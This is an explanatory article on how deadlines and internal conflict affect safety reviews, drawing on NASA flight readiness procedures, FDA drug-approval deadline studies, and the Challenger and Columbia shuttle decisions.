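# How schedule pressure and unresolved internal conflict affect safety reviews in high-hazard organisations

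## What a safety review decides and how its quality is judged

A high-hazard organisation, such as a space agency, nuclear operator or railway, is one whose errors can kill many people or cause irreversible damage. Before such an organisation launches, releases or operates a system, or keeps one running, its staff usually hold a safety review, a structured examination of whether the system is safe enough for that step. No spacecraft or reactor is free of risk, so the reviewers have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They do so on incomplete evidence, often after the date for the step has been set.

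### One review from start to finish

NASA buys seats to the International Space Station from private companies, and its Commercial Crew Program reviews each flight before launch. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) sets out the procedure. At least four months before launch, the company and the programme review what is new about the mission. The programme's manager later chairs a flight readiness review. A second review follows at agency level, where the head of NASA's space operations directorate gives or refuses approval.

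A review can begin only once the team has met the review's entry criteria. NASA lists the criteria for a flight readiness review in its general systems engineering rules. The team must have resolved the failures and anomalies from earlier flights and tests, and it must supply an updated list of single point failures, meaning parts whose failure alone could cause the loss of the mission, the hardware or the crew. On space flight programmes, the participants also receive the updated cost and schedule, so they already know what a delay would disrupt when they start hearing evidence.

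The company presents first and must show that it has verified every system, closed the actions from its earlier reviews and documented the remaining risks for NASA to accept. NASA's offices and the technical authorities, who are specialists funded from outside the programme, then report on unfinished work and past anomalies. Each office signs an endorsement stating that it has done its tasks, and keeps a log linking each task to the evidence for it.

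Reviewers discuss the material at the meeting, and NASA's general rules provide comment forms for written concerns. Someone who disagrees with the emerging decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent, an objection that is recorded and sent up to a manager with authority to settle it. The chair then goes through the open work and polls the board. At agency level, the board includes NASA's chief engineer, its chief safety officer and a manager from the company whose vehicle is under review.

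The board can approve a flight with work still open. An office that cannot fully meet the criteria for its endorsement files an exception, which describes the problem, the risk to the flight and the expected completion date. One named person becomes responsible for the action. NASA requires the programme to deal with every exception before the flight, but the chair can close one without a repair by accepting the risk. The programme keeps the signed poll, an audio recording, and minutes detailed enough for a later reader to follow the reasoning behind the decision.

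### Burden of proof, safety case, waiver, near miss

A safety review places the burden of proof either on those who say the system is safe or on those who say it is not. In the Commercial Crew procedure, the company carries the burden, because NASA withholds the certificate if the vehicle fails to meet the requirements. The choice matters most when data are missing. Suppose nobody has tested a valve at the temperature forecast for launch day. If the company must prove the system is safe, the missing test is a reason to wait, but if a worried engineer must prove it is dangerous, the engineer lacks the evidence to do so and the launch goes ahead.

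A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NASA guidance (2025) asks programmes to develop an assurance case of this kind over their whole life cycle. A safety case for a capsule's parachutes might claim that the capsule lands safely even if one parachute fails, cite drop tests, and explain why those drops resemble a real landing. The explanation gives reviewers reasoning they can challenge, which test results alone would not.

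A waiver is a documented authorisation that releases a programme from a requirement already in force. If the rules require two independent pressure sensors and one has failed, a waiver lets the vehicle fly with only the other.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance played a role in averting failure. For example, a train passes a red signal and the track ahead happens to be empty. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) narrows the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues by skill.

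### Judging a review without knowing how it ended

Whether an accident follows is a poor test of a review's quality. A careful board that accepts a 1 per cent risk on good evidence will still see an accident one time in a hundred, and a careless board that approves the same vehicle will usually see none.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information which becomes available only after a decision is irrelevant to the quality of that decision. They allow for an indirect use. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as some evidence of a bad decision. It follows that the fuller the record of a review, the less a later judge needs the outcome. From a good record, a reader can answer five questions without knowing how the flight went:

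- Was the evidence sufficient for this particular decision, in the conditions in which people would use the system?
- Did the reviewers hear the evidence against going ahead, preferably from the people who held it?
- Did the presenters state how uncertain their findings were?
- Does the decision follow from the record? If a concern appears in the presentations and is gone by the time of the poll, with no answer in between, the review has failed here.
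- Does every open item have an owner and a date?

NASA's procedure covers the last question fairly thoroughly, but the first is harder to settle by rule. NASA's success criteria for a flight readiness review include hardware that is "deemed acceptably safe" and residual risk that is acceptable. The criteria give no figure for either, so two honest boards could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

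The quality of a safety review is also hard to judge, because the absence of dissent is weak evidence on its own. The four astronauts of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, joined their flight readiness review remotely, and the broadcaster KION reported that the review produced no dissenting concerns. One would expect that result whether the board had worked through its doubts or members with doubts had kept quiet.

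Records can mislead, too. In *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture*, French and Steel (2017) draw on experience at the UK's independent Rail Accident Investigation Branch. They warn that management papers capture only part of the conversation inside an organisation, and that a maintenance record does not prove that anyone did the work. A review could therefore pass all five tests on paper even if the real decision had been made in somebody's office the day before. A review can also pass them honestly and still be wrong, because the tests measure how well the reviewers used the information they had.

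### Why accident reports are limited evidence about causes

Accident investigations supply much of the detail about how reviews fail. Investigators with guaranteed independence can, as French and Steel put it, ask the questions that nobody felt entitled to ask before. They can obtain the minutes, interview the engineers and trace causes from the factory floor to the board room. Investigations are the best way to find out how one decision came about, but they are less suited to showing what causes bad decisions in general.

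Investigators know the outcome of the events they examine, so they are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey describe the classic demonstration, which Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. People who had learned how a scenario ended overestimated the probability that people who didn't know the ending would give it.

Outcome bias is a separate error that can persist even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the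 matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online and showed each of them only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, which makes the result less surprising. But the 44 who said it should not also gave higher ratings after success (1.71 against 0.96). No group rated the decision without an ending, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

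Bunn (2020), in *Making Sure Investigators Get It Right*, doubts that professional training protects investigators from bias. He screened a list of 186 cognitive biases for their relevance to investigation work, and experienced investigators checked his ratings. They rated 25 as highly relevant, including hindsight and outcome bias, and more than half of the 25 mainly affect the analysis of evidence. In interviews, about a dozen investigators at an energy company said their workload peaked soon after that stage, when they were drafting the report and its recommendations and their energy was running low. These findings are practitioners' judgements rather than measured errors (and the list of biases came from Wikipedia), so they indicate where bias could enter an investigation but not how much does.

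Witnesses also know the outcome. French and Steel expect the accident to affect almost anything that senior managers say in interviews. They also report a study in which offshore workers answered a safety culture questionnaire before and after an accident. The first survey missed problems that came to light later. The questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect them, or the accident may have changed what people noticed and were willing to say.

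Selection is another problem because, as Baron and Hershey remark, nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. French and Steel counted the factors that their branch had identified in 124 investigations between 2012 and 2016. Staff competence and fitness was a factor in 33 of them, poor awareness of risk in 31, and organisation, resources and workload in 10. Because these figures describe accidents, they don't show how often the same weaknesses were present on days when the trains ran safely.

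Accident reports alone cannot show whether deadline pressure makes accidents more likely. Suppose an industry holds 1,000 safety reviews, ten of which end in accidents, and investigators find that eight of those ten took place under a pressing deadline. If 792 of the other 990 reviews were also under deadline pressure, the accident rate is 1 per cent both with and without pressure. If only 198 of the 990 were under pressure, the rate is about 3.9 per cent with pressure and 0.25 per cent without it, a fifteenfold difference. The ten accident reports could be identical in both cases, so investigators would also need to examine the reviews that ended well.

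The counts also depend on what investigators think they should examine. None of the 124 investigations identified safety goals and targets as a factor, and French and Steel suggest this is probably because their branch leaves goal setting to the companies and the regulator. Even a common factor can be missing from the statistics if investigators do not think it is theirs to criticise, and in some industries this may well be true of launch dates and production targets.

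### What experiments and comparisons add

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who sees which ending. Tinsley and colleagues studied near misses this way, with scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their main finding that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazards and make riskier decisions. The interpretation matters, because Tinsley and colleagues also found conditions under which a near miss prompts action instead of complacency. Dillon and Tinsley had earlier argued that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, and they distinguish this felt risk from the calculated statistical risk. In a flight readiness review, this would mean that reviewers count a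 lucky escape on the last flight as evidence in the vehicle's favour.

Participants in such experiments read a short story and answer questions. They don't have years of test data to consider, and no colleague's career depends on their answers. The results show that the error is real and common among ordinary people, but not how large it is on an actual review board.

Comparative studies examine real organisations without starting from accidents. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, on anomalies during two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. NASA staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of other goals. A fall in reported near misses can therefore mean that flights are safer or that staff are reporting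 less. According to *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, a record of only successes and failures can also mislead, because it can make a programme with several near misses look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that has had a single unusual failure.

Madsen's study is about the reporting of anomalies, the step before the review. It would help most to compare reviews that ended well with reviews that ended badly under equal pressure, using judges who read the records without knowing the outcomes. Accident inquiries almost never provide records of reviews that ended well.

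Deadlines, documentation, conflict and accountability could each affect a review at a different point. A deadline could lead reviewers to accept less evidence as sufficient, or lead a chair to close an exception by accepting a risk that a month's work would have removed. Poor documentation could keep an anomaly from reaching the board, or omit the uncertainty that an analyst attached to a figure. If a conflict is unresolved, people with contrary evidence may stop presenting it, or the board may discount the evidence because of who presents it. When accountability is unclear, two offices can each assume that the other has checked an open item, and the flight can go ahead with nobody responsible for it. The factors can also make one another worse, since a team short of time writes less thorough documents, which give people more to dispute.

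## Schedule pressure and the judgement of reviewers

Schedule pressure is any influence a date has on a safety judgement when the evidence about the system does not justify that influence. Suppose a review board accepts a doubtful seal in the week before a launch, but would have rejected it if the launch had been a month away. If the seal is the same in both cases and waiting would have harmed nobody, the date explains the difference. This can happen without the reviewers feeling hurried or knowing that the date affected them.

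Workload and cost pressure are separate problems from schedule pressure. An office with too many cases will make mistakes even without a deadline, and more staff would help. Cost pressure is a push to spend less, for instance by choosing a cheaper valve, and can also exist without a deadline. Both often accompany schedule pressure, because a month's delay costs money and leaves people with a backlog.

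When urgency is real, waiting is itself a safety risk. A crew running out of oxygen can't wait for a complete set of tests, and a patient with no other treatment may get sicker with each month that a regulator takes to review a new drug. In such cases, reviewers should weigh the deadline along with the other evidence.

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the verdict would change if the date moved by a month and nothing else did. Nobody can run that experiment on a real launch board. Drug reviews allow a closer comparison, because regulators decide hundreds of similar applications, some near a deadline and others far from it.

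### Less testing behind the same clean report

The simplest effect of a fixed launch date is that late work shortens testing. In an example with invented numbers, a system has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. Each week of testing finds 30 per cent of the faults that earlier weeks missed, and the tests never raise a false alarm. The plan allowed eight weeks of testing, but the hardware arrived six weeks late and the launch date did not change.

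It is easiest to follow with 1,000 such systems, of which 200 have the fault and 800 do not.

- After one week the tests have missed 70 per cent of the faults, and after two weeks 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. That leaves 98 faulty systems with a clean report.
- The 800 sound systems also have clean reports, so there are 898 clean reports in all. The chance that a system with a clean report has the fault is 98 ÷ 898, or 10.9 per cent.
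- After eight weeks the tests have missed 0.7⁸, or about 5.8 per cent, of the faults. About 11.5 faulty systems remain among 811.5 clean reports, which gives 1.4 per cent.

In general, after *n* weeks without a finding, the chance of a fault is 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8).

| Weeks of testing | Share of faults missed | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
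| 2 | 49% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 24% | 5.7% |
| 6 | 12% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The remaining risk is nearly eight times higher after two weeks of testing than after eight, but a board that reads only the result will miss the difference, because both reports state that testing found no serious faults. The model may also understate the risk after the short campaign, because it assumes that every week of testing is equally good. A team with two weeks may well run the quick tests and drop the slow ones, and if the fault only appears in the slow ones, the clean report hardly lowers the risk from 20 per cent.

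### How the same evidence comes to look sufficient

A deadline can also change how reviewers judge the test results they have, by shifting the burden of proof. A board will send the two-week report back for three more weeks of testing if it requires the team to show that the chance of a serious fault is below 5 per cent, but it will approve the same report if it requires proof of a fault before withholding approval.

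According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), organisations under production pressure reward people for removing the friction that safety work causes, until those who urge caution have to make the case for it. The paper describes this change as gradual, and few boards would announce it. The paper draws on earlier case studies and doesn't measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible because the drawbacks of a delay are immediate and visible, so the person proposing it gets asked for reasons.

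Schedule pressure can sway reviewers more when the data are ambiguous. A scorched seal from the last flight may mean that the seal barely held, or that it held with margin. The second reading requires no redesign and keeps the launch on time. Once a board has accepted it, the next scorched seal looks like something the organisation already understands. Sociologists call this process normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments found a similar effect in individuals, but here a whole organisation draws the conclusion and writes it into its paperwork.

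Repeatedly resetting a target date probably affects reviewers' judgement separately from other schedule pressure, though the evidence is thin. Each new date brings another round of meetings on mostly unchanged material, and staff work late to prepare for an attempt that is then postponed. An engineer who has already caused one delay may have to ask for a second. Challenger's last launch was postponed several times before it went ahead in January 1986, and Boeing's Starliner capsule went through repeated launch dates before its first crewed flight in 2024. Neither case shows how much the repeated dates affected reviewers' judgement, because the reviewers were also under other pressures.

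### Drug approvals near a deadline

The best quantitative evidence on review deadlines comes from medicine. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return it promised to review 90% of drugs on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments or treat a disease that has none. For other drugs it was 12 months, cut to 10 in 1997. Missing the target put tens of millions of dollars of staff funding at risk.

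In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined whether review deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Using data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the likelihood, in each month, that a drug still under review would be approved. For priority drugs under the new law, that likelihood was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the likelihood peaked in month 12, and the peak moved to month 10 when the deadline did, although the drop after the 10-month deadline was not statistically significant.

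The deadlines clearly changed the timing of decisions. It is harder to establish whether they made the decisions worse, and people have argued about this for years.

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted how many were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the most serious warning a US drug label can carry. They originally reported one of these outcomes for 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others.

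The FDA objected at once, saying it could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA's drug centre, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the comparison group was unusual.

Carpenter then corrected the figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 per cent of the 88 near-deadline drugs approved from 1993 to 2005 had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said that the FDA's records had missed many of them.

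The corrected ratio is three to one, down from nearly five to one, and it rests on few drugs, since 15 per cent of 88 is about 13 and 5 per cent of 226 is about 11. If a dispute over approval dates moved four of those 13 into the other group, the rates would be about 11 and 6.5 per cent. The corrected study counts only 28 per cent of the drugs as near-deadline, which is far from a vast majority, so the two sides plainly disagreed about dates as well as warnings.

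The 2012 paper examined the same question using 337 drugs and more controls, including the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's record of approvals. Compared with other drugs, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 per cent of other drugs receive a warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 means that about 15 per cent of the near-deadline drugs do. The odds that a company would stop selling some form of the drug were 1.54 times as high, but this difference could be due to chance.

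Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens late in the review, when the trial results are complete but the agency still has to settle the label, the warnings and the plan for managing risks. Data from its advisory committees suggest those discussions suffer. They also point out that everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

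FDA economists disputed this paper as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that it omits obvious confounding variables and contains several clear errors. After cleaning the data and using controls they considered plausible, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both the regulator and the people who built the original dataset have an interest in the outcome of this dispute. The pile-up of approvals around the FDA's formal deadlines is well established, but its effect on safety is contested.

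### Approvals in December

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this dispute by studying dates that no law imposes. The sample contains 3,312 US applications and 4,871 approvals by regulators in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, going back to 1980. In all, 18.6 per cent of the approvals came in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

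None of these dates has any bearing on whether a drug is safe, so the surges come unusually close to showing the effect of schedule pressure alone. An official quota would have produced a peak in September, when the FDA's reporting year ends. The three economists instead attribute the surges to "desk-clearing", the wish to begin the new year or come back from a holiday without old cases waiting.

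They then counted reports of adverse effects in the United States and the European Union. December drugs had about 20 per cent more reports than drugs for the same diseases from the same years. The European result is statistically strong, but the American one is barely significant even at the lenient 10 per cent level when drugs are compared within the same disease and year. The increase was similar for month-end drugs.

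Reports are a rough measure of harm, because a popular drug has more users and so gets more reports. The American result held after controlling for the size of a drug's market. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether regulators save their hardest cases for December, and found that December drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for a lax December review either. The excess of reports appeared only among drugs that the FDA actually approved in December, not among those that would have been due then if the FDA had kept to its timetable.

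The effect of workload is hard to separate from that of the date. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each US drug approved that month drew about 10 per cent more reports. The regulators may have been overloaded, or they may have worried that the year's total looked low. The data can't show which, partly because rejection dates are not public. The version in an economics journal, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), keeps the main conclusion that approvals before informal deadlines are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

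The working paper converts its result into between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is the product of 77 December approvals a year, 1,200 adverse reports for an ordinary drug, a 20 per cent excess, and the 7.6 per cent of reports that involve a death. This calculation attributes the whole excess to hasty review, so the figure is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a count of deaths. The paper also leaves open the possibility that faster approval does good on balance if regulators are usually too cautious, since it has no data on the patients the drugs helped.

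Several differences limit how far these studies apply to spacecraft or reactors. A drug regulator reviews other organisations' products, while many engineering boards belong to the organisation that wants to go ahead. The regulator mostly judges finished trials, whereas an engineering team under pressure can drop tests it has not yet run. Some of the harm from a hasty drug review comes from a wrong dose or missing warning on the label, which can be corrected while the drug stays on sale, but a launch has no equivalent correction. The drug studies do show that expert reviewers with a full file and no stake in the product bunch their approvals before dates that have no medical meaning. Engineers who do have a stake are probably affected too, but the 20 per cent figure and the odds ratios come from drug reviews and may not hold for engineering.

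### The Challenger teleconference

The best-known engineering case is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of stacked segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract, and more senior managers elsewhere in NASA held the authority to launch. The main record is the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

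Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-ring joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after gas eroded a secondary seal on an earlier flight, the agency placed a constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The flight readiness review of 15 January followed every prescribed step, but its documents, which were several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings.

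On 27 January the mission management team called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and asked everyone whether anything would prevent another attempt the next morning. Nobody mentioned the boosters. By the afternoon the forecast overnight temperature was in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C), and the team discussed frozen drains, the fire suppression system and the water supply for the emergency showers.

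In Utah, the Thiokol engineer Robert Ebeling heard the forecast and called his colleagues together. They were adamant that the cold was far outside anything they had tested or flown. Thiokol presented its concerns to Marshall in a first call at 5.45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, understood the company to be recommending a delay and thought the programme's senior managers should hear of it. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the matter higher was his.

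The second call began at about 8.45 p.m. Thiokol had sent charts on earlier erosion and on laboratory tests of the seals, and its engineer Roger Boisjoly explained why cold rubber might fail to close the joint in time. The company recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

Mulloy argued that the data did not show that temperature caused the leaks, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm flight. He also objected to a new launch limit on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately.

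This caucus, with the line to NASA muted, lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the general manager, said a management decision was needed and told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and the engineers had no vote. When the call resumed, Joseph Kilminster, the vice-president for booster programmes, told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. He signed a statement to that effect, which Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had declined to do.

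Nobody had produced new data during the caucus, but the facts that had supported a delay at nine o'clock were being used to justify a launch by eleven, because "inconclusive" now counted in favour of going ahead. Lund testified that Thiokol had ended up having to prove that the booster would not work, and Boisjoly described the same reversal of the usual burden of proof in readiness reviews. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven astronauts.

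### Did anyone knowingly trade safety for the date?

The Commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation against launching at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Its report also describes heavy production pressure and waivers that senior managers never heard about. The report is usually read as showing that managers understood the danger and launched anyway.

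The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of an organisation that broke rules to meet its goals, and by her account in Columbia Magazine, the Challenger launch looked like typical misconduct. She changed her mind after working through the archives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake by people who were following their organisation's rules.

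In her account, the decision developed over years. When engineers first found erosion, they analysed it, judged that the joint had enough margin, and recorded the judgement in the formal review. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and they later accepted somewhat worse erosion on the same grounds. Throughout, they treated schedule and budget as ordinary engineering constraints, much like weight limits, so nobody felt they were choosing the date over the crew. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for hospital safety staff, highlights two causes in her book besides the timetable. Knowledge was scattered among groups that didn't share it, and the culture encouraged people to play down or explain away unwelcome test results.

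Telling the two readings apart requires knowing what people believed before the accident. If managers were gambling, their private estimates of the danger should have been worse than their official ones. The Commission's own evidence tends to support Vaughan. The Commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor the Marshall project managers appeared to think the erosion critical, and that the Marshall managers believed there was ample margin as long as the joint passed a leak check. Even Boisjoly had a rationale for continuing to fly. He testified that it was on one of his charts that night, which he had taken unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington. He was alarmed by the cold, which was outside the range his rationale covered.

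Boisjoly had also written a memo to his managers in the summer of 1985. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he warned that without a dedicated team to fix the joint, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". This counts against any claim that nobody could see the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the managers agreed with him and flew anyway.

On the same day as the teleconference, managers gave up a launch date without argument because of crosswinds, which they would not have done if they had been determined to launch whatever the conditions. Crosswinds had an accepted limit, but the managers recognised none for O-ring temperature. This is the pattern to expect if schedule pressure works through judgement, because it would affect decisions that were open to interpretation and not those governed by explicit limits.

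The caucus is the hardest part for Vaughan's reading to explain. She argues that the engineers' charts were weak by the standards both organisations normally applied, because they could not show a clear relation between temperature and damage, and that the managers held them to the usual standard. That may be true, but nobody held the recommendation to launch to the same standard, and there was no flight experience near 26°F. A board that needs strong evidence to stop but will go ahead without it is under schedule pressure, even if its members don't believe it is.

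The two readings therefore differ more over intent than over whether the date mattered. In a later account of her research, Vaughan says that she contradicts the Commission on fact as well as interpretation, and she sums up the accident as "mistake, not misconduct". The documents support her fairly well on the years of flying with eroded seals but leave more doubt about the last evening, because most of what we know about it comes from witnesses who testified after seven people had died and had good reason to remember their own part kindly.

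The remedy depends on which explanation is accepted. Punishment and stricter rules might deter managers who knowingly take risks, but they do little to stop people who believe they are following the rules. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after again growing used to a recurring fault.

### Counter-measures

Entry criteria are the most common protection. If a programme writes down in advance that it needs eight weeks of testing, a report based on two weeks can't reach the board unless someone openly asks for an exception. The crosswind decision suggests that people respect a limit they agreed on before the pressure began. But the rest of the Challenger record shows that such criteria offer little protection against hazards that they omit or that staff can repeatedly waive, since the flight met every formal condition of its readiness review.

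Schedule margin is spare time that the plan does not assign to any task. In the testing example, six weeks of margin would have covered the hardware delay and kept the remaining risk at 1.4 per cent. Margin only helps if managers leave it alone until something goes wrong, and it is tempting to use it up by promising an earlier date.

A more thorough remedy is to set the date after the evidence is in. This needs a stopping rule, because testing has diminishing returns. In the example, the third week of testing lowers the chance of a fault from 10.9 to 7.9 per cent, and the eighth only from 2.0 to 1.4. A team could first decide what chance of a fault is acceptable, then announce a date once it has reached that level. The drug data offer indirect support, because the FDA's approvals did not bunch at these points in the review before Congress imposed the deadlines. The data don't show that reviews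 without a deadline were better, and the extra time made patients wait longer for treatment.

Cohen and colleagues propose two low-cost measures for dates that nobody can abolish, such as the end of the year. A regulator could cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could put year-end approvals into a "holding tank" and review them again in early January, before the drugs go on sale. An engineering board could copy the second idea by confirming a late-night decision the next morning, with the engineers who had objected present.

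Neither proposal has been tested in a trial, and the support for entry criteria, margin and later dates comes from reasoning and single cases. Carpenter and colleagues mention in a footnote that the FDA began to relax its adherence to the review deadlines in the spring of 2008. Comparing the drugs it approved before and after that change could provide better evidence, though the agency has since changed how it reviews drugs in other ways too.

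## When fixes are made: deferral and the risk run meanwhile

A deadline that hurries an approval can also postpone a repair, because fixing a fault takes time out of the schedule. Meanwhile, people may go on using a system that they know is faulty. Interim risk is the risk run between the discovery of a fault and its repair. If the fault causes accidents at a steady rate, the expected number of accidents in that period is:

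expected accidents = accidents per unit per year × units in use × years until the repair

An operator can lower the total risk run before a repair by repairing sooner, using fewer of the affected aircraft or reactors, or taking a temporary precaution that makes each one safer. When the fault grows, as a crack does, the risk rises with each month of waiting, so an estimate based on the initial rate will be too low.

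Organisations that postpone a repair make four decisions, which they often treat as one:

- Whether to fix the fault. The alternative is to accept it for the life of the system.
- By when to fix it. This depends on how long it takes to find the cause and to design and test a remedy.
- Whether to keep operating meanwhile. This depends on the interim risk and on the harm that a stoppage would do.
- Who may extend the date. If the repair team can move its own deadline, the interim risk can grow without anyone reviewing it.

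The programmers' timetable for new software is not evidence that the aircraft is safe to fly in the meantime. But if a manager announces that the software will be ready in April, colleagues may assume the aircraft can fly until then.

### Foam on the space shuttle

The space shuttle's external tank held very cold propellants and was covered in insulating foam. NASA's design rules allowed almost no debris to come off the tank, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions that had usable images. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a piece of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank.

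On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after the launch of flight STS-112, a piece of this ramp, about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, broke away. It hit the ring that attached one booster to the tank and left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep. The shuttle returned safely.

NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss of bipod foam as an in-flight anomaly. NASA had classed every earlier bipod loss it noticed that way. The classification would have required part of the agency to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. The shuttle programme's control board, chaired by the programme manager Ron Dittemore, instead gave the external tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction.

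The board set a deadline of 5 December for finding out why the foam came off, although the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after the planned launch and return of STS-107, Columbia's last flight, so NASA had decided to fly twice before learning the cause.

At the STS-113 flight readiness review on 31 October, managers discussed whether to keep flying. The external tank project argued that lost foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, and wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that the area would keep its foam. The managers agreed to call the foam loss an accepted risk.

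After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about 10 per cent. Two of these losses were discovered only during the investigation, and another was on Columbia's final flight, so it is fairer to use the four that NASA had noticed by October 2002. Those four give a rate of nearly 6 per cent per flight, or a chance of about 11 per cent of at least one loss in two flights. The safety office's figure implies a 2 per cent chance over two flights. Most foam losses did no serious harm, so the chance of losing a shuttle was much lower than either figure.

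The documents for the STS-107 readiness review did not mention the STS-112 foam loss. The programme's rules required the review to discuss open anomalies but not open actions, so labelling the foam loss an action in October had also kept it out of the January review. Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later foam from the same ramp struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

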